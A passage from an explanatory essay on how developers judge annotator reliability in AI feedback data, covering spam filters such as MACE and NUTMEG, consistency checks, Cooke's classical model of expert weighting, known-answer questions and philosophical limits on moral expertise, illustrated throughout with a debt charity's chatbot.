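| Share classified correctly if nobody is removed | 85% | 81% |

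A filter has to beat the last row to be worth using as a spam detector. None of the filters beat it on the survey at any setting. On DICES, MACE and Cohen's kappa beat it as long as they removed fewer than 10 per cent of annotators, while CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. The best results came from removing 2 to 4 per cent, or two to five people. Even a perfect filter that stopped at five would have left 14 of the 19 spammers in the data.

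The researchers also measured how far filtering moved each item's average label from the genuine annotators' average. On the survey, this error changed little until a filter had removed about 5 per cent of people, and then grew. On DICES, it grew much faster under CrowdTruth than under the other methods. Some growth is unavoidable because an average over fewer people is less precise, but a filter that mostly removed spammers should have reduced the error.

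The standard deviation of all the labels and their entropy, which RGPO also uses to measure disagreement, were two further measures of how varied the answers were. CrowdTruth lowered both the most. MACE and Cohen's kappa lowered entropy by less, and lowered the standard deviation only on the survey. A fifth measure, which compared the full spread of answers with that of the genuine annotators, gave less clear results. Less variety isn't bad in itself, since removing people who click at random would also reduce it. Whether the filters removed noise or genuine opinion depends on how spammers behave.

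Most of the spammers gave answers about as varied as everyone else's, so no filter based only on labels could reliably identify them. Those who stood out were less random than the genuine annotators, because they kept giving nearly the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues then replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. When the simulated spammers answered at random, all three methods detected them well. When they always gave the most common answer in the dataset, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa did worse than removing nobody, because these spammers agreed with many other annotators.

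MACE detected all of these fixed spammers on DICES but failed on the survey. The same answer was the most common one for most survey questions, so a spammer who always gave it matched MACE's estimate of the truth. In the charity's case, if the majority had accepted all 100 replies, the constant clicker would have looked like the best annotator on the panel.

### How researchers identified the spammers

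The finding that spammers are less random is weaker than it looks. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, excluded the 19 raters for low-quality work, such as taking suspiciously little time or giving every conversation the same label. Anyone who gives every conversation the same label has an entropy of zero by definition. The low-entropy spammers show up most clearly in this dataset, so the exclusion criterion probably accounts for part of the result.

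In the survey, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) read each person's written answers and dropped 59 of the 207 responses for spam or incompleteness. The later study counts 40 of those 59 as spam. Because these judgments didn't depend on the rating scales, they are a fairer test of filters that use only ratings. They may still have missed careful cheats or mistaken honest people who write badly for spammers, and Fleisig and colleagues accept that such labels aren't certain.

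They considered 22 datasets and could use only these two. Many of the others had never recorded who the spammers were, or their owners no longer had the data. Two datasets are enough to show that popular filters can do more harm than good on questions of opinion, but not to establish 5 per cent as a general limit, which presumably varies with the amount of spam and the subject. Everyone in both datasets answered every question, while Aroyo and colleagues say that most annotation tasks collect only three to five ratings per conversation, which would give a filter much less data to work with.

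### A separate true label for each group

A developer could use a model that allows for disagreement instead of removing fewer people. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes one assumption in MACE so that each item has a true label for each subgroup of annotators, and an annotator who is trying gives her own subgroup's label. If the two dissenters in the earlier example of five annotators formed a subgroup, they could disagree with the other three on 20 replies without lowering their estimated competence.

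Ivey and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated annotators, about 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels, and five of the annotators labelled it. The researchers varied how often the groups truly disagreed, from never to always, and how often annotators spammed, from 0 to 25 per cent of the time. NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more, MACE and the other standard methods still found the majority's labels but increasingly missed the minority's.

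NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels, though fewer than the majority's. With five annotators per item and a minority of 20 per cent, about a third of items have no minority annotator. For those items, the minority's label has to be estimated from other items that the majority labelled the same way. Smaller groups need far more data. In a second simulation, five annotations per item gave 92 per cent accuracy for a minority of 30 per cent, but a minority of 10 per cent would have needed more than 15. NUTMEG also tends to overestimate disagreement when the groups hardly disagree.

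The simulated data matched NUTMEG's assumptions. Each group had one opinion on each item, and NUTMEG received each person's group as input. The comparison shows how much worse a single-truth model can do when such groups exist, but not how often they exist.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people who had given their gender, age, race and education. They trained language models to predict how each demographic group would label new examples, then compared the predictions with labels from people whose ratings they had not used in training. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw annotations. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The researchers read the offensiveness examples and found that people disagreed about matters such as whether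 swearing makes an encouraging remark offensive, and that these disagreements didn't follow the demographic groups.

That result points to the serious objection that somebody has to choose the groups. If the charity grouped its annotators by age and gender, the clerk would be in a group that mostly disagreed with her, and NUTMEG would count her dissent as spam, just as MACE does. To avoid this, the charity would have to group together people who have worked in courts, which means suspecting that court experience mattered before it saw the results.

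Demographic traits often explain little of the disagreement between raters. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the model allowed traits to interact. These figures are low partly because the prompts differed so much from one another, but grouping raters by demographics would still miss plenty of disagreement. Workers may also misreport their traits. In the survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 52.0 per cent of workers said they would answer questions about age untruthfully, and 41.5 per cent said the same about gender.

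*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how they label. This avoids asking personal questions and might put the clerk with others who share her view. However, people who always click "acceptable" also label alike, so the method could group them together and treat their clicks as a "true" opinion.

A real group can also be wrong. If annotators from one region all remember an old court deadline, NUTMEG will infer the old deadline as their true label. That label accurately reflects what they believe, but the court will apply the new deadline. The model works best for questions whose answers can properly differ between groups, but it can't identify those questions.

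### People who disagree with themselves

Comparing groups assumes that each person has a view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, drawing on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion. They searched a dataset of chatbot ratings for people who had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person had given the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

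The researchers found 44 cases in which the repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by hand. They attributed 25 to the person having no real preference, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a simple factual question. In 14 cases, the person could reasonably have judged the reply in more than one way. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The reply was neutral, which might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The sorting relied on the researchers' judgment, and because they selected cases where the ratings differed, the counts can't show how common these kinds of ratings are overall.

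Wording also affected harm ratings. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 71 per cent of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart.

The strongest reason to filter some feedback is that people sometimes rate the same thing inconsistently. If a person's rating moves from 10 to 100 when nothing has changed, discarding it loses no information about what they want. A consistency test compares people only with themselves, so a clerk who makes the same complaint every time would pass.

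The measure behind the study's best-known result is less convincing. It came from the PluriHarms ratings, where nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used an indirect measure:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within one theme / variance expected if her ratings were grouped at random

They read a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But Li, Mire and colleagues had written the prompts at graded levels of harm, from benign to plainly dangerous. An annotator who gives every prompt about reactors 90 and every prompt about banking 20 has a ratio of 0. Another gives mild prompts 20 and severe ones 90, whatever the theme, and her ratio is about 1 if each theme has a similar mix of mild and severe prompts. The second annotator is paying closer attention, but she scores little better than random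 on this measure.

The paper's headline figure of 18.6 per cent changed verdicts seems to add together the results of two separate tests, as 28 out of 150. According to the appendix, the majority verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators was counted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half was. Removing the less consistent half would then have changed about 11 per cent of verdicts, and some close ones might have flipped with any random half of the annotators.

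Ghafouri and colleagues found no distinct group of bad annotators. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, and demographic or psychological traits hardly predicted it. If ordinary, conscientious people give some uninformative answers, it makes more sense to discard those answers, or to stop asking annotators to rate greetings, than to exclude the people who gave them.

### How much to filter, and on what evidence

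When labels are the only evidence, a developer should remove very few people. For questions of opinion, under 5 per cent is a reasonable starting point. That allows up to nine removals from a panel of 200 and none from the charity's original panel of five. If the true spam rate is near the 15 to 19 per cent in the two datasets, this limit would leave most of the spam in place. The case for relying on agreement is much better on questions with a right answer, such as the date of a court deadline.

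Removing more people safely requires a different kind of evidence. Low agreement can still show whom to check first, and the pattern of disagreement is also informative. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that annotators of political posts in Setswana, a southern African language, confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout the project, because indirect criticism in the language falls between the two. In later batches they began to confuse all the labels with one another, which looked more like inattentive labelling. The clerk's disagreements would resemble the first pattern, because they would be concentrated on soothing replies.

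Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that a 5 per cent repeat rate adds only about 5 per cent to the cost. Repeats expose people who guess, but not someone who always clicks "acceptable", because that person's answers are perfectly consistent. Attention checks with obvious answers can catch that person, as long as the right answer isn't always "acceptable".

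Time spent on a task is a weaker sign of poor quality. In the survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 41.5 per cent of workers said that when a task had a minimum time, they filled it by doing something else, and 22.4 per cent said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too quick. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) combined time with attention checks, consistency and the number of written comments. Flagged people were then reviewed by hand, and a thoughtful comment could be reason enough to keep someone's ratings. Developers should keep a record of the answers they remove so that others can check the decision later.

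The clerk would pass all of these checks, and she would explain in her comments why she objects to the soothing replies. The lender's employee would probably pass too, since he can read carefully and answer consistently while steering people towards loans. Spam checks don't detect conflicts of interest, so the charity would have to ask its annotators who employs them.

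## Testing sources on questions with known answers

Attention checks and repeated items can show that annotators are paying attention and answering consistently, but not that their answers are right. A tester can check that by asking questions with known answers. Risk analysts have developed this method furthest, because they often need scientists to estimate quantities that nobody can measure before a decision is due.

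### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, introduced the best-known method in the late 1980s and called it the classical model. Analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Experts answer *target questions*, the ones the client needs answered, and *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst already has or will soon get. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a seed question from a study of food poisoning. Laboratories had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for Salmonella in one year and found it in 200, and the experts had to estimate the number of positive samples.

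For each question, an expert gives three figures. She thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the low one, an even chance of falling either side of the middle one, and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the high one. The three figures create four bands, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the analyst turns these answers into weights:

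1. Find the shares s₁ to s₄ of the M seed answers that fell in each band, and measure how far they are from the ideal: D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)].
2. Work out how often an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would get a D at least this large by chance. This probability is her *statistical accuracy*.
3. Measure her *informativeness*, which is how far her probabilities differ from an even spread over all the plausible answers. For one question it is 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄), where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the plausible range that her bands take up. Average this over the seed questions.
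4. Multiply the two scores. An expert whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff gets zero instead.
5. Divide each product by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the debt charity asks three specialists ten seed questions about percentages, such as the share of court claims that go undefended. The table shows an informativeness score for each specialist, based on their typical answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

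| | Hal | Iris | Jon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical low, middle and high figures | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 | 48, 50, 52 |
| Seed answers in each band | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 | 2.58 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Jon gave by far the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside them on six of the ten questions, when he expected one. Even without the cutoff, his weight would have been only about 0.5%. Hal and Iris get equal weights because Iris's narrower ranges make up for her lower accuracy, so the charity's combined forecast is the simple average of theirs.

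Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the gap between 0.83 and 0.39, because on ten questions both experts count as well calibrated. But the weights still reflect the full gap, so if Hal and Iris had given equally narrow ranges, he would have got about twice her weight.

Analysts usually choose the cutoff by trying several and keeping the one whose combined forecast scores best on the seed questions. This can exclude most of a panel, and in one study of melting ice sheets only two experts received any weight. Low scores are common. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05.

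### Do the weights improve forecasts?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When Colson and Cooke scored both combinations on all the seed questions, performance weights got the higher product of accuracy and informativeness in all but one study. That comparison is biased toward performance weights, because the weights and cutoff were set using the same questions.

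They therefore also set the weights on 80 per cent of the seed questions, scored the result on the other 20 per cent, and averaged over every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. But the typical performance-weighted product fell from 3.4 times the equal-weighted one, when all the questions were used for both weighting and scoring, to 1.4 times on questions held back from the weighting. In the worst case, a San Diego study of surgical procedures, the performance-weighted product was less than half the equal-weighted one.

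The gain on held-back questions came entirely from informativeness, which roughly doubled. Statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters of what equal weights achieved, so a client who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights. A higher product of the two scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the weights are designed to raise it. Colson and Cooke report one result that avoids this problem, because the scoring doesn't reward a middle estimate for being close to the truth. In Justin Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of earlier studies, the middle estimate of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74 per cent of 75 million comparisons. Those comparisons repeatedly reuse the same experts and questions, so their huge number adds little.

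By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights on held-back questions in 42 of them. But performance weights had lower statistical accuracy on average, 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. They helped most when the panel included a very good expert. The typical ratio of the two products was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 in the other studies.

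The same researchers tested whether differences between experts are due to luck. If they are, shuffling a panel's answers among its members should produce panels much like the real one. They made 1,000 shuffled panels for each study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. By luck alone, this would be expected in only two or three studies. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others at this kind of question, but it doesn't show that ten seed questions are enough to identify them.

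### What critics say

Robert Clemen, an early critic, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later applied the same approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another says 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50 per cent. If the tester removes one tail, heads are ahead by one, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined chance of heads rises to 68 per cent, so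 the removed tail is given only a 32 per cent chance. Each removal shifts weight towards whoever did worst on the missing question. A sound method could therefore fail Clemen's test, but other tests are needed to show that the method is sound.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to help much because valid measures of expertise are so hard to construct. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objects that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Those data are evidence against the view that weighting never helps. However, Cooke co-wrote both of the large validation studies, and the critics' concern about small tests is serious. Cooke himself calculated that an expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time will outscore a perfectly calibrated one in 24 per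 cent of tests with five seed questions, and in 14 per cent of tests with ten.

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef that 58 experts had made before the monitoring data came in. They found that weighting can improve forecasts but that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance. They thought seed questions were useful mainly because they let the analyst check which combination works better, even if the answer is equal weights. Equal weighting also takes much less work, since it needs no test.

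### From seed questions to target questions

The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. The most direct test is to wait for the target answers and see whether the experts given the most weight came closest. Colson and Cooke note that this is rarely possible, because clients consult experts about things they can't observe in time.

Splitting the seed questions tests only whether skill carries over from one seed question to another, because the questions that set the weights and the ones that check them come from the same list. The experts could pass this test and still fail on target questions of a different kind. An analyst could make the test harder by holding back a whole topic at a time. In the charity's case, she might set the weights using questions about court procedure and check them on questions about how people in debt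 behave.

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the target. Predictions in the same subject are best, and past facts from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. In one study, the target was the effect of a parasite on a species of oyster it had only recently infected, so no data existed. The analysts used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. This was a sensible choice, but Hanea and Nane admit that nobody yet knows how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects.

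Skill at one task may not carry over to another, even within the same subject. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. Seed questions should therefore have the same format as the target questions. They should also test more than memory, because recalling a published figure is different from judging the uncertainty of an unpublished one.

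If the clerk gets nearly every question about court deadlines right, that is a good reason to trust her on deadlines and a weaker reason to trust her on whether a frightened person will open a letter. It is hardly a reason to trust her on how the charity should balance comfort against usefulness.

### Known-answer questions in crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing companies use a simpler version, and trust workers according to how many known-answer questions they get right. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied how many of these questions to use when workers estimate quantities such as prices, since each one replaces a question whose answer is unknown. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives the resulting rule of thumb, which is to use about as many test questions as the square root of the number of labels a worker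 provides. A worker who supplies 100 labels would therefore answer about ten.

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) names a lopsided mix of correct answers as the biggest threat to such tests. If nearly all the test replies are acceptable, someone who always clicks "acceptable" will pass.

When a company reuses a small set of test questions, workers can also learn to recognise them from the repeats. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify these questions collectively and save their effort for them. A good score then shows only that the worker recognised the question.

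Preferences between chatbot replies are harder to test, because many pairs have no right answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that the better reply in a test pair must be nearly certain and that the pair must look like ordinary work. In their experiments, such pairs revealed how annotators were behaving better than the usual attention checks did. Their theory also suggests that when annotators adjust their effort to the test, the company's loss from being unable to see that effort falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Halving the loss therefore takes nearly four times as many questions.

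They also point out that developers train a language model on data from many people and other models, so developers can't judge one annotator by how well the finished model performs. A test on questions with known answers can grade each annotator separately.

### A few trusted judgments among many bad ones

Agreement alone can't identify the reliable sources when most are unreliable, as the mirror solutions to the Dawid–Skene model showed. A few trusted answers can make up for this. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, imagine a manager who wants to pick the best items from a large collection and has workers to rate them. Each worker rates a random selection. A fraction α of the workers are reliable, while the rest may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The manager rates a few random items herself.

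The method relies on reliable workers roughly agreeing, and so forming one large group. If a fifth of the workers are reliable, at most five separate groups can be that large. The manager then needs to rate only enough items herself to see which group agrees with her. Without her ratings, dishonest workers could copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but shuffle the items, and no one could tell from the data which group was honest.

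Suppose the manager wants the top fraction β of the items and will accept a set whose average quality is up to ε worse than the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method succeeds with 99 per cent probability if the numbers of ratings are at least some constant times

1 / (β α³ ε⁴) for each worker, and ln(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²) for the manager

Neither number depends on the size of the collection. With β at 0.5, ε at 0.2 and half the workers reliable, the formulas give 10,000 for the workers and 150 for the manager, ignoring the constants. If only a tenth of the workers are reliable, the manager's number rises to 230, but the workers' rises to 1.25 million, which is impractical. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for workers is probably higher than necessary, and the result is more useful as evidence of what is possible than as a plan for a real project.

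The guarantee assumes that reliable workers make independent errors and broadly share the manager's ranking. The manager also gives her ratings after everyone else, so that dishonest workers can't adapt to them.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extend the idea to estimation and learning more generally. If half of a dataset is real and the other half is an identical copy shifted to one side, no method can tell which half is real. A method can still return both answers with a guarantee that one is about right. They show that when a fraction α of the data is real, a short list of answers is often enough, and its length depends on α, not on the amount of data. Trusted data can then be used to choose from the list. The number of trusted points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, because each useful point can rule out a share of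 the remaining candidates. In an ideal case, three points that each halve the list would reduce eight candidates to one. The chosen answer can't be better than the best one on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough candidates.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show that correct answers can be recovered from a crowd even when only a small minority is reliable. If each person answers r yes-or-no questions, there are 2^r possible patterns of answers. When reliable people answer without error and make up more than 1/2^r of the crowd, the true pattern for any set of r questions must have a frequency above 1/2^r. At least one other pattern must then be no more common than 1/2^r, so the method can rule it out. Doing this for every set of r questions leaves only a limited number of substantially different overall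 answers, and a fixed number of trusted answers is enough to choose between them. With ten questions each, the reliable group can be as small as about one person in 1,000. However, the method needs a very large crowd. For 1,000 questions, it needs on the order of a million people if each answers two, and 10³⁰ if each answers ten.

In the main example, a company has old product ratings from a mixed crowd and wants to know what students like, but it never recorded who was a student. It can pay a few students to rate some random products and use their answers to recover the students' preferences from the old data. If it paid pensioners instead, the same data could reveal the pensioners' preferences. So when people want different things, the choice of trusted sample determines whose preferences count as the truth.

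### Who writes the answer key

A known-answer test sets the weight given to the clerk's advice by comparing her answers with a key that the charity fixes before judging that advice. That weight stays the same even if the assistant follows her advice and button presses fall, whereas under score-based trust it would depend on what happened to the presses. This avoids the circularity as long as the key doesn't itself depend on the button.

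Fixing the answer key in advance is not enough if the key itself comes from button presses. Suppose the charity picks 20 pairs of replies in which one got far more presses than the other, and marks the more popular reply as correct. In six of these pairs, the popular reply is soothing and the other is blunt. The clerk chooses the blunt reply in those six and the popular one in the other 14, so she scores 70 per cent. The pass mark is 80, so the charity drops her before she comments on any new replies. Although this test looks more objective, her weight still depends on button presses, as it did under score-based trust.

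Liu, Cai and colleagues select their test pairs with a reward model trained on earlier human comparisons. They choose only pairs where the model is nearly certain which response is better, which makes a careful annotator less likely to disagree. But a reward model can be very confident about a preference it should not have learned, and an annotator who correctly disagreed with it would then fail the test.

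An answer key can also consist of earlier opinions. For *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022), researchers collected ratings of 90 videos in a pilot study, chose five of the videos as test items, and used them to remove unreliable raters from the main study. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes starting with a small set of known answers and using the crowd's own answers to create many more. Both methods are inexpensive ways to catch careless workers, but on a disputed question they amount to trusting workers who agree with an earlier crowd instead of the current one. Hiring experts to write the key doesn't always resolve the dispute either. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes that even expert assessors disagree about how relevant a search result is.

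The manager in Steinhardt and colleagues' model has the same power over the result. Reliable workers in the model are those who broadly share her ranking, which is reasonable when she is choosing items for herself. But if the charity's manager supplied the trusted ratings and liked soothing replies, the method would efficiently find the annotators who agreed with her, even if they were a small minority, and discard the clerk's ratings.

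The charity and the clerk could agree on an answer key before either sees the results, using questions that don't assume an answer to their dispute, such as when court deadlines fall or what share of past users lost their case by default. If the clerk did well, the charity should trust her more on how to help people meet deadlines. But she and the lender's employee might do equally well, and then their scores wouldn't help the charity choose between them when they disagreed about what the assistant is for.

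## Whether value judgments can have a track record

A track record is a list of past answers that somebody can mark right or wrong. Weather forecasters have one, and so do the experts whom analysts score with Cooke's model. The court clerk could have one on court deadlines. It is much less clear how anyone could mark her view that the debt charity should care less about comforting people. The charity has to decide what it wanted from her before it tries to mark that view.

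### What the annotators are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which call for different checks. In *extension*, annotators extend the designers' judgment. In *evidence*, they provide evidence, which may concern a fact about the world or what a community thinks. In *authority*, their choices bind the designers to some degree. Coyne considers two checks, agreement with the designers and agreement with other annotators, and similar reasoning applies to the task score.

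| What annotators provide | Agreement with designers | Agreement with other annotators | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | Suitable | Suitable, because they all have the same target | Suitable if the designers stand by the score |
| Evidence about a fact | Suitable only where the designers know the answer | Useful if errors are independent | Suitable if the score depends on that fact |
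| Evidence about a community's views | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, unless the score measures those views |
| Authority as representatives | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned with RLHF and described in 2022. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a flexible cut-off of 75 per cent. The screening makes sense for this purpose, because an annotator who often disagrees with the researchers is bad at predicting what they would say, even if her own views are better than theirs.

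If the charity's managers wanted feedback that extends their own judgment, they could read a sample of the clerk's disputed choices and see whether they agreed with her. They might find that they also preferred the blunt replies. Her choices would then extend their judgment better than button presses do, and weighting her by button presses would be a mistake even by the managers' own standard.

Anthropic took a different approach in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Its researchers said they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their written dialogues, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose data was very poor. They hoped varied data would be worth as much as a smaller, more heavily checked set. Coyne classes this as evidence because the researchers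 wanted judgments they couldn't have supplied themselves.

When a question has a right answer, agreement among careful people is informative, and not filtering on agreement leaves that information unused. Not filtering is easier to defend for a word like "harmless", which two careful people can understand differently. But it didn't give the crowdworkers authority, because Anthropic had picked them for their writing and not to represent anyone. Coyne also notes that the researchers discussed hard cases with workers in an ongoing Slack channel, which brought some of the researchers' own opinions back in.

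Measuring a community's views requires a varied group, so removing people who disagree with the majority distorts the result. If a third of a town dislikes a phrase, about a third of a good sample should dislike it too. Someone can still have a track record at *predicting* the town's views. A developer could ask her what share of residents will dislike each phrase, survey the residents, and compare her predictions with the results.

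None of the three checks suits annotators with authority. Coyne quotes Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, who found that taking proper account of minority groups' labels made a toxic-comment classifier score worse. If trust depended on scores, those groups' labels would count for less. Gordon and colleagues instead ask the developer to decide openly which groups' labels should count, and in what proportion. Coyne also warns against advertising one role for annotators while using them in another. A company that rejects annotators for disagreeing with its researchers can't fairly say that the public chose its model's values. If it says so, it may appear to have handed over responsibility that it has kept.

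Even a fair check fails if annotators answer different questions. OpenAI's instructions called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and an annotator could have judged this by company policy, community standards or her own opinion. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators often agree so little. Before comparing annotators' records, a developer should ask them all "Which reply best fits our policy?", "Would most people here find this offensive?" or "Should the system be able to say this?", depending on the role it wants them to play.

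### A dose, a dam and a joke

Coyne gives medication dosage as an example of a factual matter. A developer can compare a doctor's past answers with prescribing guidelines and with what happened to patients, and ten laypeople who agree with one another shouldn't outvote her. But choosing a dose can also involve a value judgment. A dying patient may have to choose between less pain and a clearer head, and the doctor's record on safe doses is no evidence about which he should prefer.

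Suppose the residents of a valley have to decide whether to build a dam. Engineers can predict its cost, its power output and the area it will flood, and their past predictions help show how far to trust them. The residents should decide whether the power is worth the loss of forty houses. A resident who misjudged the cost of every earlier project deserves little weight as a forecaster but should still have a full vote. If planners weighted residents by how much their advice raised the power output, the people whose houses would flood would probably be the first to lose their say.

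Annotators' contribution is harder to identify when they judge whether a joke is offensive. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of what a community thinks, so the developer should record how opinion divides, not just the majority's verdict. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) treats making similar judgments as a skill. A student from a minority group may be better than her white classmates at distinguishing a racist joke from a merely distasteful one, so classmates who oppose racism may sensibly defer to her. Sliwa adds that a person's background doesn't guarantee this skill.

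The two accounts differ on whether a developer can find out what is offensive by surveying the community. If offensiveness depends on what the community thinks, a good survey is enough. If it is something people can perceive well or badly, most of the community could be wrong, and the survey would only measure how common the mistake is. Sliwa makes a similar point about a rude email, where the question is whether the recipient would be *reasonably* offended. An annotator could predict every recipient's reaction correctly and still be a poor judge of which reactions were reasonable.

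### The credentials problem

Philosophers have discussed how anyone could establish a record on questions of this kind. Their difficulty, known as the credentials problem, has four premises:

1. To rely on an adviser's moral judgment over her own, a person needs evidence that the adviser is more likely to be right.
2. The natural evidence would be the adviser's past advice, checked independently.
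3. The only way to check past moral advice is to judge the moral questions oneself.
4. Someone who can judge them well doesn't need the adviser, and someone who can't will mark the record badly.

It follows that the people who most need a moral expert can't identify one, even if moral experts exist.

Sarah McGrath has done much to develop the third premise. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) sets out McGrath's 2008 argument that nobody has a check on moral judgments that isn't itself seriously controversial. She added that philosophers have studied moral questions for a long time without coming to agree. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath turned this into a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that moral questions have objectively correct answers. People readily defer to physicists on hard questions about physics.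 If there are hard moral facts too, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem just as normal.

McGrath explained the contrast in *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert. Someone who knows no meteorology can check a forecast by going outside, and someone who can't make shoes can tell which cobbler's shoes are comfortable and durable. But if two moral philosophers with different theories give opposite advice, a listener has to use her own moral judgment to decide which is right. McGrath regards this as a difference of degree, since unrest in a society, for example, may be some evidence that its arrangements are unjust.

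Known-answer questions don't solve the problem. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, points out that nearly everyone knows the simple moral rules, such as the presumptions against deceiving or injuring people. Questions about these rules would have agreed answers, but nearly everyone would pass. People want an expert for the harder cases, where their judgments conflict. Scientists can test competing theories against observations that both sides accept, but Cholbi argues that in hard moral cases, people disagree about the judgments that would have to serve as observations. The charity could easily write a known-answer question about whether the assistant may lie about a deadline, but not one about how much comfort to give up for usefulness.

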